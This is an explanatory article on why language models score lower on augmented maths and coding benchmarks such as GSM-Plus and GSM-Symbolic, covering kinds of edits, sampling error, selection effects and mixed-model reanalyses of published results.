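# Why language models score lower on augmented benchmarks, and what difficulty tiers show

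## What an augmented benchmark changes and what it keeps fixed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most benchmarks have an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of items on which its final answer matches the key. An augmented benchmark is a version of an existing benchmark with altered questions, stricter marking, or both. Models often score lower on the augmented version, sometimes by tens of percentage points. The lower score may come from something the model cannot do, but it may also come from harder questions, mistakes in the new questions, or luck.

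Three benchmarks recur in this literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and are graded only on the final number. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a subject and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. A program compares the model's final answer with the key and allows for equivalent ways of writing it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model has to edit the project's code, and a task counts as resolved if its tests then pass.

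Many different programs can solve the same coding task, so a key with one right text would be useless, and graders run the code instead. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did this for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. To estimate it they draw n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and compute

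1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They then average over tasks. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is just the share of single attempts that pass, and it plays the part that accuracy plays elsewhere. One of their example tasks had a pass probability of 0.17. A single run will mark such a task right about one time in six.

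### The gap, and why people go looking for it

The gap is accuracy on the original benchmark minus accuracy on the augmented version, in percentage points. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight altered versions, or variants, of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 93.25% on the originals and 85.58% on the variants, a gap of 7.67 points. It solved both questions in 81.54% of original-variant pairs, so it solved only the original in 11.71% and only the variant in 4.04%. The gap is the difference between these last two percentages.

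Some researchers report the relative drop instead, which can change how models compare when their starting scores differ. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, fell from 13.42% to 8.12%. This 5.3-point drop is smaller than GPT-4's, but it is 39% of LLaMA-2-7B's starting score, compared with 8% for GPT-4. GSM-Plus calls this relative drop the "performance drop rate", while *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for the plain difference in accuracy, with a negative sign for a decline.

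People build augmented versions partly because older benchmarks become saturated. Once the leading models all score in the nineties, their scores differ too little to rank them reliably, and Jimenez and colleagues gave saturation as a reason for building SWE-bench. Another reason is that test questions can leak into training data. Popular test sets are on public web pages, and developers train models on text from the web, so Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, argue that gains on GSM8K may overstate what models can do. They add that a published set of variants can leak too, so their method generates new ones on each run. Even without a leak, a model can score well by exploiting patterns in the questions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that in DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 2 is the most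 common answer to questions that begin "How many", so a model can get some of them right without reading well.

Writing a new benchmark would address all of these worries. Changing an old one takes less work and lets researchers compare results item by item, because each variant comes from a known original. The comparison is less reliable when the changes are poorly controlled.

### One item, changed in every way

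Take an invented item in the style of GSM8K. The answer is 4 × 12 − 30 = 18.

| Edit | Text of the item | Answer | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 | original |
| Rename | A nursery fills 4 crates with 12 seedlings each and sells 30 seedlings. How many seedlings are left? | 18 | answer-preserving |
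| Irrelevant clause | As the original, plus: "The oven has room for 6 trays." | 18 | answer-preserving |
| Renumber | A bakery fills 17 trays with 46 rolls each and sells 389 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 393 | method-preserving |
| Extra step | As the original, but the baker then gives half of the remaining rolls to the staff. | 9 | method-changing |
| Reverse | A bakery fills 4 trays with the same number of rolls each, sells 30 and has 18 left. How many rolls were on each tray? | 12 | method-changing |
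| Missing number | A bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells some of them. How many rolls are left? | none | method-changing |

An answer-preserving change leaves the correct answer and the solution steps as they were. A fully competent solver answers 18 to both the seedling version and the version that mentions the oven, and its accuracy over many such items stays the same, apart from chance. If the edits are sound, a drop in accuracy points to brittleness or contamination. Brittleness means that answers turn wrong under changes that should not matter to a competent solver. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data, which helps more with the familiar wording than with a new one. Wrong answers can show where the solver made its mistake. A solver that answers 42, for example, has taken the oven's 6 trays for the number baked (6 × 12 − 30).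 However, a model that has merely stored "18" alongside a story about trays can pass all these edits, because 18 stays correct throughout.

Renumbering removes that possibility. A method-preserving change alters the numbers or the setting, and so usually the answer, but keeps the method of solution the same. In the renumbered rolls item, a competent solver still multiplies and subtracts, and gets 393. If accuracy drops, the model may have relied on a stored answer, its arithmetic may be weak, or the original item may have rewarded a wrong method. A solver who misreads the original story and computes 30 − 12 still gets the correct answer, 18. On the renumbered version, the same mistake gives 389 − 46 = 343, which is marked wrong, so the score falls even though the solver is no worse. When they built GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues noted this weakness of marking only the final answer, since some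 solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

A method-changing edit alters a question so that the original method no longer solves it. Someone who is good at word problems should notice the change and work out a new method, getting 9 for the question with the extra step and (18 + 30) / 4 = 12 for the reversed question. When a number is missing, the right response is to say that the question has no definite answer. A drop in score on these items is the hardest to interpret because the new question may be harder than the original. The extra-step item takes three operations instead of two, so interpreting a drop requires knowing how the model does on unrelated three-step questions. The type of error can settle some cases. A solver that answers 18 to the extra-step item has probably used the old method rather than made a mistake in halving.

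The new answer may be a formula instead of a number. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (Hong, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) starts with a merchant who can invest in either $5,000 of jewelry, which will rise by 2.5%, or $8,000 of gadgets, which will rise by 1.2%. The larger profit is $125. Replacing 2.5% with x% changes only a few characters but turns the task into algebra with a condition, and the answer becomes 50x dollars if x is above 1.92 and $96 otherwise.

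Strengthening a benchmark's tests changes how answers are marked but leaves the questions the same. Suppose the rolls item is a programming task, a function `rolls_left(trays, per_tray, sold)`, and the original test runs it once, on 4, 12 and 30, and expects 18. A program that returns `sold - per_tray` passes, but fails if we add a test with 17, 46 and 389. A correct program passes every valid test, so a drop in score is evidence that the old tests accepted wrong programs. If graders keep the old tests, add new ones and mark the same programs again, the score can fall or stay level, but it cannot rise. Results can improve when the questions are varied instead, and *GSM-Plus* contains many pairs where a model fails the original and solves the variant. For HumanEval, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported reductions in pass@1 of up to 19.3% from strengthened tests.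 SWE-bench has clear room for stronger tests too. Of its items, 40% have two or more tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, while for the other 60% a single such test decides whether the reported problem is gone.

### Cases near the boundaries

The definitions can be hard to apply, for example when a paraphrase removes a helpful cue. "How many rolls are left?" strongly hints at subtraction. "How many rolls are on the shelf at closing time?" has the same answer and the same steps, but the reader has to work out that sold rolls leave the shelf. Li, Hu and colleagues give four conditions for a harmless rewording: the meaning, the reasoning and the answer all stay the same, and the text stays clear. The shelf version arguably meets all four, so it counts as answer-preserving, and a lower score on it is real evidence of how much the model relies on cue words. Deleting "each" from "A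 bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each", however, makes the text unclear. It can then mean 12 rolls in all, so the answer key may no longer be correct.

Harder arithmetic is a more common problem. Changing 4 × 12 to 17 × 46 keeps the method but adds a long multiplication and then a subtraction with borrowing. A person working in their head would make more mistakes too. The change is correctly labeled "method-preserving", but a lower score may not reflect a failure to understand the problem. Builders can reduce this effect by keeping the number of digits fixed. For example, 6 trays of 14 with 55 sold leaves 29, and takes about as much effort as the original. They also have to check that the new numbers fit the story, because 4 trays of 12 with 60 sold would leave −12 rolls.

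Hong and colleagues divide their catalogue of 44 edits into representational changes, which alter a question's form but keep its logic, and structural changes, which alter the reasoning that the answer requires. They count a change of value as structural, so their scheme groups the renumbered rolls with added steps and reversed questions, while this classification puts them in a separate category. Their grouping is defensible because new numbers require new computation. This classification keeps renumbered items separate because they share their parent's whole method, so they can expose a stored answer without also requiring the solver to find a new approach.

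Whether a misleading variable name changes a coding problem depends on the task. Renaming the function's third parameter from `sold` to `baked` doesn't change what the program does. If the task is to say what a finished program prints, the change is answer-preserving, and a competent reader ignores the new name. If the task is to write the program from a description, the effect depends on whether the description explains the parameter. If it says that the third number is the count of rolls sold, a careful programmer can still write the correct program. If only the original name explained that number, the renaming changes the task or breaks it.

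*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) lists an expected response for each of seven families of edits. For six of them, including paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, it is "same answer"; for unanswerable questions, it is to refuse or flag the problem. If the rolls item ended with "Ignore the sale and count only what was baked," the correct answer under this scheme would still be 18, but an obedient assistant would answer 48 if that line came from the person asking. All four models in the study fell below 80% of their own baseline at some strength of conflict, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from bad reasoning and how much from following a different instruction than the scheme expects.

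### The GSM-Plus catalogue

GSM-Plus combines these kinds of variants in a real augmented benchmark. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the variants, and human annotators then corrected the drafts that broke the rules. The table below uses the same kinds as the rolls table, and its last column gives the percentage of drafts that met all the criteria.

| Type in GSM-Plus | What the rewriter does | Kind | Drafts that passed |
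|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical substitution | swaps numbers for others with as many digits | method-preserving | 91.51% |
| Digit expansion | lengthens numbers, such as 16 to 1600 | method-preserving | 92.60% |
| Integer-decimal-fraction conversion | turns 2 into 2.5, or 1/4 into 0.25 | method-preserving or answer-preserving | 84.24% |
| Adding operation | adds a statement that calls for another step | method-changing | 75.75% |
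| Reversing operation | makes the old answer a given and an old given the unknown | method-changing | 29.76% |
| Problem understanding | rewords the question | answer-preserving | 97.49% |
| Distractor insertion | adds a statement on the topic that does not affect the answer | mostly answer-preserving | 88.25% |
| Critical thinking | deletes a statement that the solution needs | method-changing (no answer) | 87.77% |

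Two rows do not fit neatly into one kind. Converting 2 dollars to 2.5 dollars changes the answer, while converting "he lost 1/4 of his marbles" to "he lost 0.25 of his total marbles" does not. SEGO-13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, still got the marble variant wrong because it subtracted 0.25 of a marble. In the distractor example that Li and colleagues print, the variant adds that a woman who sells duck eggs feeds two eggs to her parrot and that a neighbour gives her two to replace them. The final answer is unchanged, but the addition is relevant because the solver has to see that minus two and plus two cancel. The remark about the oven does not require this extra reasoning.

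Results split along the same lines. Accuracy mostly held, and sometimes rose slightly, on same-length number swaps and rewordings. It fell much more on added steps, reversed questions and distractors. On questions with a missing statement, most open models failed almost completely because they invented the missing fact. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of edits. Missing-statement items, which require a different sort of response from all the others, account for about a third of it. Without them, GPT-4's gap shrinks from 7.67 points to 5.09, and that of the larger open model LLaMA-2-70B from 16.67 to 10.99.

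Li and colleagues also tested people on 50 originals and their 400 variants. Accuracy was 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the variants, which the researchers take as a sign that the variants are no harder. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who score near 100% on both sets have almost no room to show a difference in difficulty, and some variants need more steps by design.

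The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models lose less, but the edits still rank in the same order. Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, at its medium reasoning setting and found a gap of 0.07 points on paraphrased GSM8K questions, 1.28 on GSM-Symbolic (which generates new names and numbers from templates) and 3.83 on GSM-Plus. For o3, another OpenAI model, the gaps were 0.19, 2.18 and 5.06, and most of their 14 model settings showed the same order. Their own variants rewrite the story and its facts while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. GPT-5 lost 2.59 points on those, far more than on paraphrases, although both edits are meant to preserve the answer. Part of the reason may be that the procedure discards some variants on which three other models all agreed, because they are likely to be too easy, so the remaining items tend to be harder.

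### Invariance tests and contrast sets

Both halves of the idea were in print by 2020, before chatbots, when the models being tested were usually text classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing such models the way engineers test software. Its invariance test makes an edit that should not alter the output and counts how often the output changes anyway. Swapping one place name for another changed a commercial program's rating of a tweet as positive or negative in 20.8% of cases. A second test makes an edit that should push the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the rating more positive, but with the same program it did in 34.6% of cases. Both tests come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks the relation between two outputs and does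 not need to know the right answer to either. Answer-preserving benchmark variants are invariance tests for which the right answer is also known.

In contrast sets, introduced by Gardner and colleagues, experts instead make small edits that usually change the correct label, such as replacing a few words to turn a negative film review positive. Across ten datasets, model accuracy fell by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which credits a model only if it gets every example in a set right. Contrast sets and invariance tests catch opposite faults. A model that gives the same output for every input passes every invariance test but does badly on contrast sets, while one that reacts to every change of wording may do tolerably on contrast sets but badly on invariance tests.

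Gardner and colleagues warn that their sets have only negative predictive power, and the same is true of every kind of variant described here. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near that item, while a success shows only that the model handled the few edits someone thought to make. A model that scores the same on the rolls and the seedlings may still fail when the question is reversed.

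## How large a gap chance and selection can produce

A model can score several points lower on the variants than on the originals even if it finds them no harder. A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of items, and another draw of equally hard items would give a somewhat different figure. If a model answers each of n independent items correctly with probability p, its measured accuracy typically misses p by about one standard error, which is

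√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a score at 90% accuracy on 100 items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model whose true accuracy is 90% may well score anywhere from 84% to 96%. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 5 points on 100 items. Halving it takes four times as many items. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, it is 0.8 points at 90% accuracy.

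The gap between two scores includes the sampling error of both. If a model's scores on two unrelated sets of 100 items each have a standard error of 3 points, the gap has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. A model that is equally good on both sets will therefore show a gap of more than 8 points, in either direction, about one time in 20.

Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model picks its most probable next word at every step, so that a rerun gives the same answers. The score still contains chance error, because details of the questions are arbitrary. If the original question had mentioned 14 rolls and a nursery instead of 12 rolls and a bakery, some answers might have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

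### Clusters and pairs

Writing 50 variants of each of 100 questions gives 5,000 items, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points at 90% accuracy. This is far too small, because variants of one question are not independent. A solver who doesn't understand discounts will miss nearly all 50 variants of a question about a discount. If each question has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results on two variants of the same question, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula gives. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 2.1 points. At ρ = 1 it is 3 points, the same as for the 100 questions without variants, and the extra 4,900 items add no information about how the model would do on new questions.

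For the gap itself, the shared difficulty is an advantage, provided that we compare each variant with its own original. Take a model that gets 90 of 100 originals right and 84 of their 100 variants, one variant per original. If the two sets had nothing to do with each other, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 4.7 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose that the model lost six items and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way only once in 32 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the same 6 points could also come from 14 losses and 8 gains, and a split at least that uneven turns up 29% of the time. With b losses and c gains among n pairs, the standard error of the gap is

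√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which gives 2.4 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Two accuracies alone cannot distinguish these cases, which is why it helps that GSM-Plus reported losses and gains separately.

### Keeping only the items a model once solved

Chance produces a larger gap when researchers use a noisy result to choose the items. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each item in a pool. A researcher runs it once, keeps only the items it solved, and writes equally hard variants of them. The model's original score on the kept items is 100% by construction, but it solves 60% of the variants on average, so the gap is 40 points.

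Real pools mix easy and hard items, which makes the effect smaller. If the model solves item i with probability pᵢ, that item survives the first run with probability pᵢ, so the kept items lean towards the easy ones. Their expected accuracy on a fresh run is the average of p² divided by the average of p, and the gap that selection alone produces is

1 − E[p²] / E[p] = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p].

The term p(1 − p) is zero for items the model always or never solves, so only items it solves some of the time contribute.

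| Pool, with average accuracy of 60% | Accuracy of a fresh run on the kept items | Gap from selection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every item solved 60% of the time | 60% | 40 points |
| Half the items always solved, half solved 20% of the time | 87% | 13 points |
| 60% of items always solved, 40% never | 100% | none |

Researchers can correct for the selection effect by running the original items again after choosing them and using the second score as the baseline. Greedy decoding gives the same answers on a second run, so the baseline has to come from a fresh set of harmless variants.

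Selection can also make a model appear to improve on the variants. If the researcher keeps only the items that the model failed, its original score is 0%, and its score on the variants is 60 points higher in the first pool and 20 points higher in the second. A milder selection effect arises when developers choose among versions of a model by their scores on the original benchmark. If five versions are equally good and each is measured with an independent error of 3 points, the highest-scoring version will on average look about 3.5 points better than it is, and it will lose that advantage on any new test.

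### GSM-Symbolic

The dispute over *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, shows how much these points matter in practice. The researchers turned 100 random questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. One question asks how many bouncy balls are in a new tube if a boy also has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the total is 62. The answer is 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions that ensure a consistent, whole-number answer. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions, each set with one version of every original. They reviewed ten samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

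Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models: 21 open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight solved examples. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma-2-9B and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The score on the 100 originals tended to lie above the middle of the scores on the 50 sets, often by more than one standard deviation. They reported that this held for 21 of the 25 models and suggested contamination as one explanation. When they changed only the names, the original score was much closer to the middle. Changing the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread.

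They then changed the difficulty by removing or adding clauses. In one original question, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The M1 version removes the price drop, and the answer becomes $36. P1 adds a further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. P2 keeps that change and adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which makes the answer $18.

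The last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | 100 originals | M1 | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | NoOp |
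|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop on NoOp, over 65 points. Llama-3-8B did no better when it was first shown eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and no distractor, or eight examples from NoOp itself. Some weaker models improved a good deal after seeing solutions to the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this result notable but do not explain it.

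GSM-Symbolic concludes from these results that the models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to elaborate pattern matching than to real logic. Its abstract goes further, hypothesizing that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The gaps used as evidence differ greatly in size. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on the plain variants and 32 on NoOp, and it would be odd for one explanation to cover both.

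### The first statistical replies

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reanalyses the published scores, starting with the spread between sets. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a variance of 100 × p(1 − p), so some spread is expected by chance. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B (trained further to follow requests) scored between roughly 69% and 81% across the 50 sets. Its 74% on the original questions is by itself compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 65% to 82%.

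The reported extremes are also unsurprising. The best and worst of 50 draws from a bell curve lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average. Gemma-2-9B's set scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so its best and worst scores would be expected to differ by 13 or 14 points. The binomial formula gives a larger standard deviation, 4.1 points, for 100 independent questions at 79% accuracy. The observed value is smaller, as expected, because every set contains the same 100 templates.

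Ivanova and colleagues apply the same argument to the harder versions. As accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, p(1 − p) grows, so the spread should widen even if the model's reasoning is no less stable. This explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it. On P2, the spread for Gemma-2-9B was 6.0 points, while 100 independent questions at 42% accuracy would give 4.9.

They next tested whether each model's accuracy on the originals differed from its accuracy on the variants by more than chance would allow. They used the conventional 5% threshold, counting a difference as statistically significant if a model equally accurate on both would show one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Three models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B), one did significantly better (Llama-3-8B), and 21 showed no significant difference.

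Two of those four results probably come from a mistake in the published table. It lists identical GSM-Symbolic results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, 25.6% with a standard deviation of 3.25, and does the same for the two versions of Llama-3-8B, at 74.6%. Different models are unlikely to match so closely. In a later rerun on the variants, the base Gemma scored 47.7% and the tuned one 22.8%, while the base Llama scored 47.4% and the tuned one 69.9%. The table seems to repeat the tuned models' figures in the base models' rows. If so, the largest fall in the study (24.4 points, for Gemma-7B) and the largest rise (13.6 points, for Llama-3-8B) both compare one model's score on the original questions with another model's score on the variants.

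There was a weak trend across models. To avoid counting near-copies twice, Ivanova and colleagues picked one model from each of seven families and tested whether the differences leaned in one direction. The two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. For NoOp it was 0.016 in both groups, the lowest value this test can give with seven models. Each of the 25 models also did significantly worse on NoOp when tested alone, so chance does not explain that gap.

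They lacked the answers to individual questions, so they could not compare each variant with its original. This makes their tests for the plain variants less sensitive than the design allows, and some of the 21 null results may be real gaps that the tests missed. Mirzadeh and colleagues had made the opposite error by treating the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 set scores. The average of 50 sets with a standard deviation of 3 points has a standard error of only 0.4, so under that test a gap of a single point counts as significant. But the originals are themselves one set of 100 questions, so their score should be compared with the spread of single-set scores. On that scale, Gemma-2-9B's original score was 2.6 standard deviations above its average set score, Phi-3.5-mini's was 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's was less than 0.1 above.

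In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so it is a mistake to model a reasoner as a weighted coin. They therefore looked at questions that Gemma-2-9B had solved in their original form and found that it did not always solve the renamed versions.

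This is the selection effect again. Any model that solves some questions only some of the time will score below 100% on questions chosen because it solved them once, even if the original names gave it no advantage. The result does show that names affect some of Gemma's answers, which is a fair criticism. But it cannot show that Gemma does worse on renamed questions than on the originals, because it leaves out the questions Gemma failed originally and solved after the renaming.

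The critics also doubted that the variants were equally hard. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models add numbers of various lengths, and estimated how often each would get all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole gap of 5.9 points. For the tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the difference was 0.8 points. Both differences come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter, but not how much they do overall.

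Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in solutions written by the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The model got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K, 98.3% on the variants and 97.1% on P2. At the first two rates, arithmetic errors in four-equation solutions would lower the score by about 2 points more on the variants than on GSM8K, out of a gap of about 8 points. On P2, which needs more steps, arithmetic errors might lower the score by 9 or 10 points more than on GSM8K, but it fell by 45.

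### A separate difficulty for every template

The rerun that exposed the doubtful table rows came with a better analysis. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 21 open models again on the 100 originals and 5,000 variants, and so had every single answer. They fitted what statisticians call a mixed model, which they write as

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id).

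Written out, this says that the probability p of a correct answer to a question from template t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + uₜ.

The left side is the log-odds, which runs from minus to plus infinity and equals 0 at 50%. Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ is how easy template t is for this model, and it appears as "1 | Id" in the short form. The formula is called "mixed" because it combines one fixed number, b, which is the quantity of interest, with random uₜ drawn from a bell curve whose width the fit estimates. Every question is measured against its own template, so a template that the model always solves or always fails provides almost no information about b.

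Researchers usually report b as an odds ratio, eᵇ. For Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, the ratio was 0.23, meaning the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.23 times the odds on the original. This shift in log-odds lowers accuracy by 31 points, from 50% to 19%, on a template where the model has an even chance with the original, but by only about 6 points, from 98% to 92%, on an easy one.

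To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues repeated the following procedure 2,000 times: they drew 100 templates at random with replacement and refitted the model. They kept each template's original and variants together because the data are clustered by template. They had first used a single fit with textbook standard errors, but changed the method when some fits failed to converge and reviewers asked for more checks. Results from the two methods disagreed for about 11% of the estimated effects.

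With the prompt of the original study, the scores of 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm, and only Phi-2's change remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This is weaker evidence of a general decline than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be a little easier than their typical variant, that raises every model's score on the originals.

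There was a reason to expect that, because the variants contain larger whole numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two collections, far more than chance would produce. The original paper reported that the range of numbers did not grow significantly, but that finding was based on the length of the answers, and the paper also noted more three-digit answers.

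To see how much this mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The rolls item from the previous section contains 4, 12 and 30, so its load is 0.60 + 1.08 + 1.48 = 3.16. The renumbered version, with 17, 46 and 389, has a load of 5.48. Making one number ten times larger adds 1. The measure leaves out fractions and numbers written as words, and it takes no account of which operations the question needs. They then added it to the model, shifted so that its average is zero:

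Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1 | Id).

Now b describes the difference between originals and variants with the same number load. For Phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. The table shows the effect of controlling for number load for the eight models with a significant change. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between originals and variants.

| Model | Originals → variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio with number load controlled (p-value) |
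|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% → 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% → 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
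| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |

Four of the eight gaps were no longer significant after controlling for number size, but number size does not necessarily explain those four gaps. For Gemma-2B, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. The control made a large difference for Phi-3.5-mini and hardly any for Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained for mathematics.

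A more direct test used a Python interpreter to do the arithmetic instead of the models. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight solved examples in the prompt so that each solution was a short Python function that stored the quantities as named variables and returned the calculated result. The models copied the format, and the interpreter ran their code. A longer version of this prompt also listed the given quantities and the quantity to find. Two more prompts kept the solutions in English, one plainly worded and the other under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution".

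With the short code prompt, Phi-2's accuracy barely changed on the originals, from 60.0% to 63.0%, but rose from 39.7% to 66.6% on the variants. The 20-point gap and the effect of number load both disappeared. This is close to decisive evidence that Phi-2 could set up the variants as well as the originals, and that the gap with the original prompt came from arithmetic errors.

The results for the other models are harder to interpret. For five of the eight, the gap was not significant under any of the four new prompts. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, neither of which had shown a number effect under the original prompt, Długosz and colleagues see no better explanation than patterns learnt from training data, though they cannot rule out simple sensitivity to format. Llama-3-8B's gap also disappeared under the English prompts, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, partly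 because it often returned nothing. Accuracy that low left little room for a further drop on the variants.

### What a null result leaves open

The re-analysis covers only open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which excludes the four OpenAI models in the original study. It also leaves out P1, P2 and NoOp, where the drops were largest, so it is not evidence against those findings. However, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun with newly written distractors on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, found that the NoOp drop almost disappeared once a check removed ambiguous distractors.

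Rerunning a benchmark adds error that formulas for sampling error don't include. Długosz and colleagues compared their gaps with the published ones, model by model, and the differences had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, although both groups used the same questions and tried to use the same prompt. Newer versions of the model files, small formatting details and the repeated table rows may each explain some of this variation. The average difference was only half a point, so the overall gap was much more consistent between the two studies than the gaps for individual models.

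A gap that fails to reach significance may still be real. Mathstral-7B's drop of 6.9 points was significant, while the tuned version of Llama-3-8B lost 7.1 points and its drop was not. For Phi-3-medium, which lost 2.8 points, the plausible odds ratios ran from 0.13 to 1.56, a range that includes both a severe decline and a clear improvement. The originals limit how small a gap the comparison can detect, because each question has 50 variants but only one original, which a model gets either right or wrong. Scores on single sets of 100 questions vary by about 3 points, so a gap has to reach roughly 6 points to stand out, however many variants the researchers generate. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, they would need templates for about 800 different questions.

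## Stricter test cases for generated code

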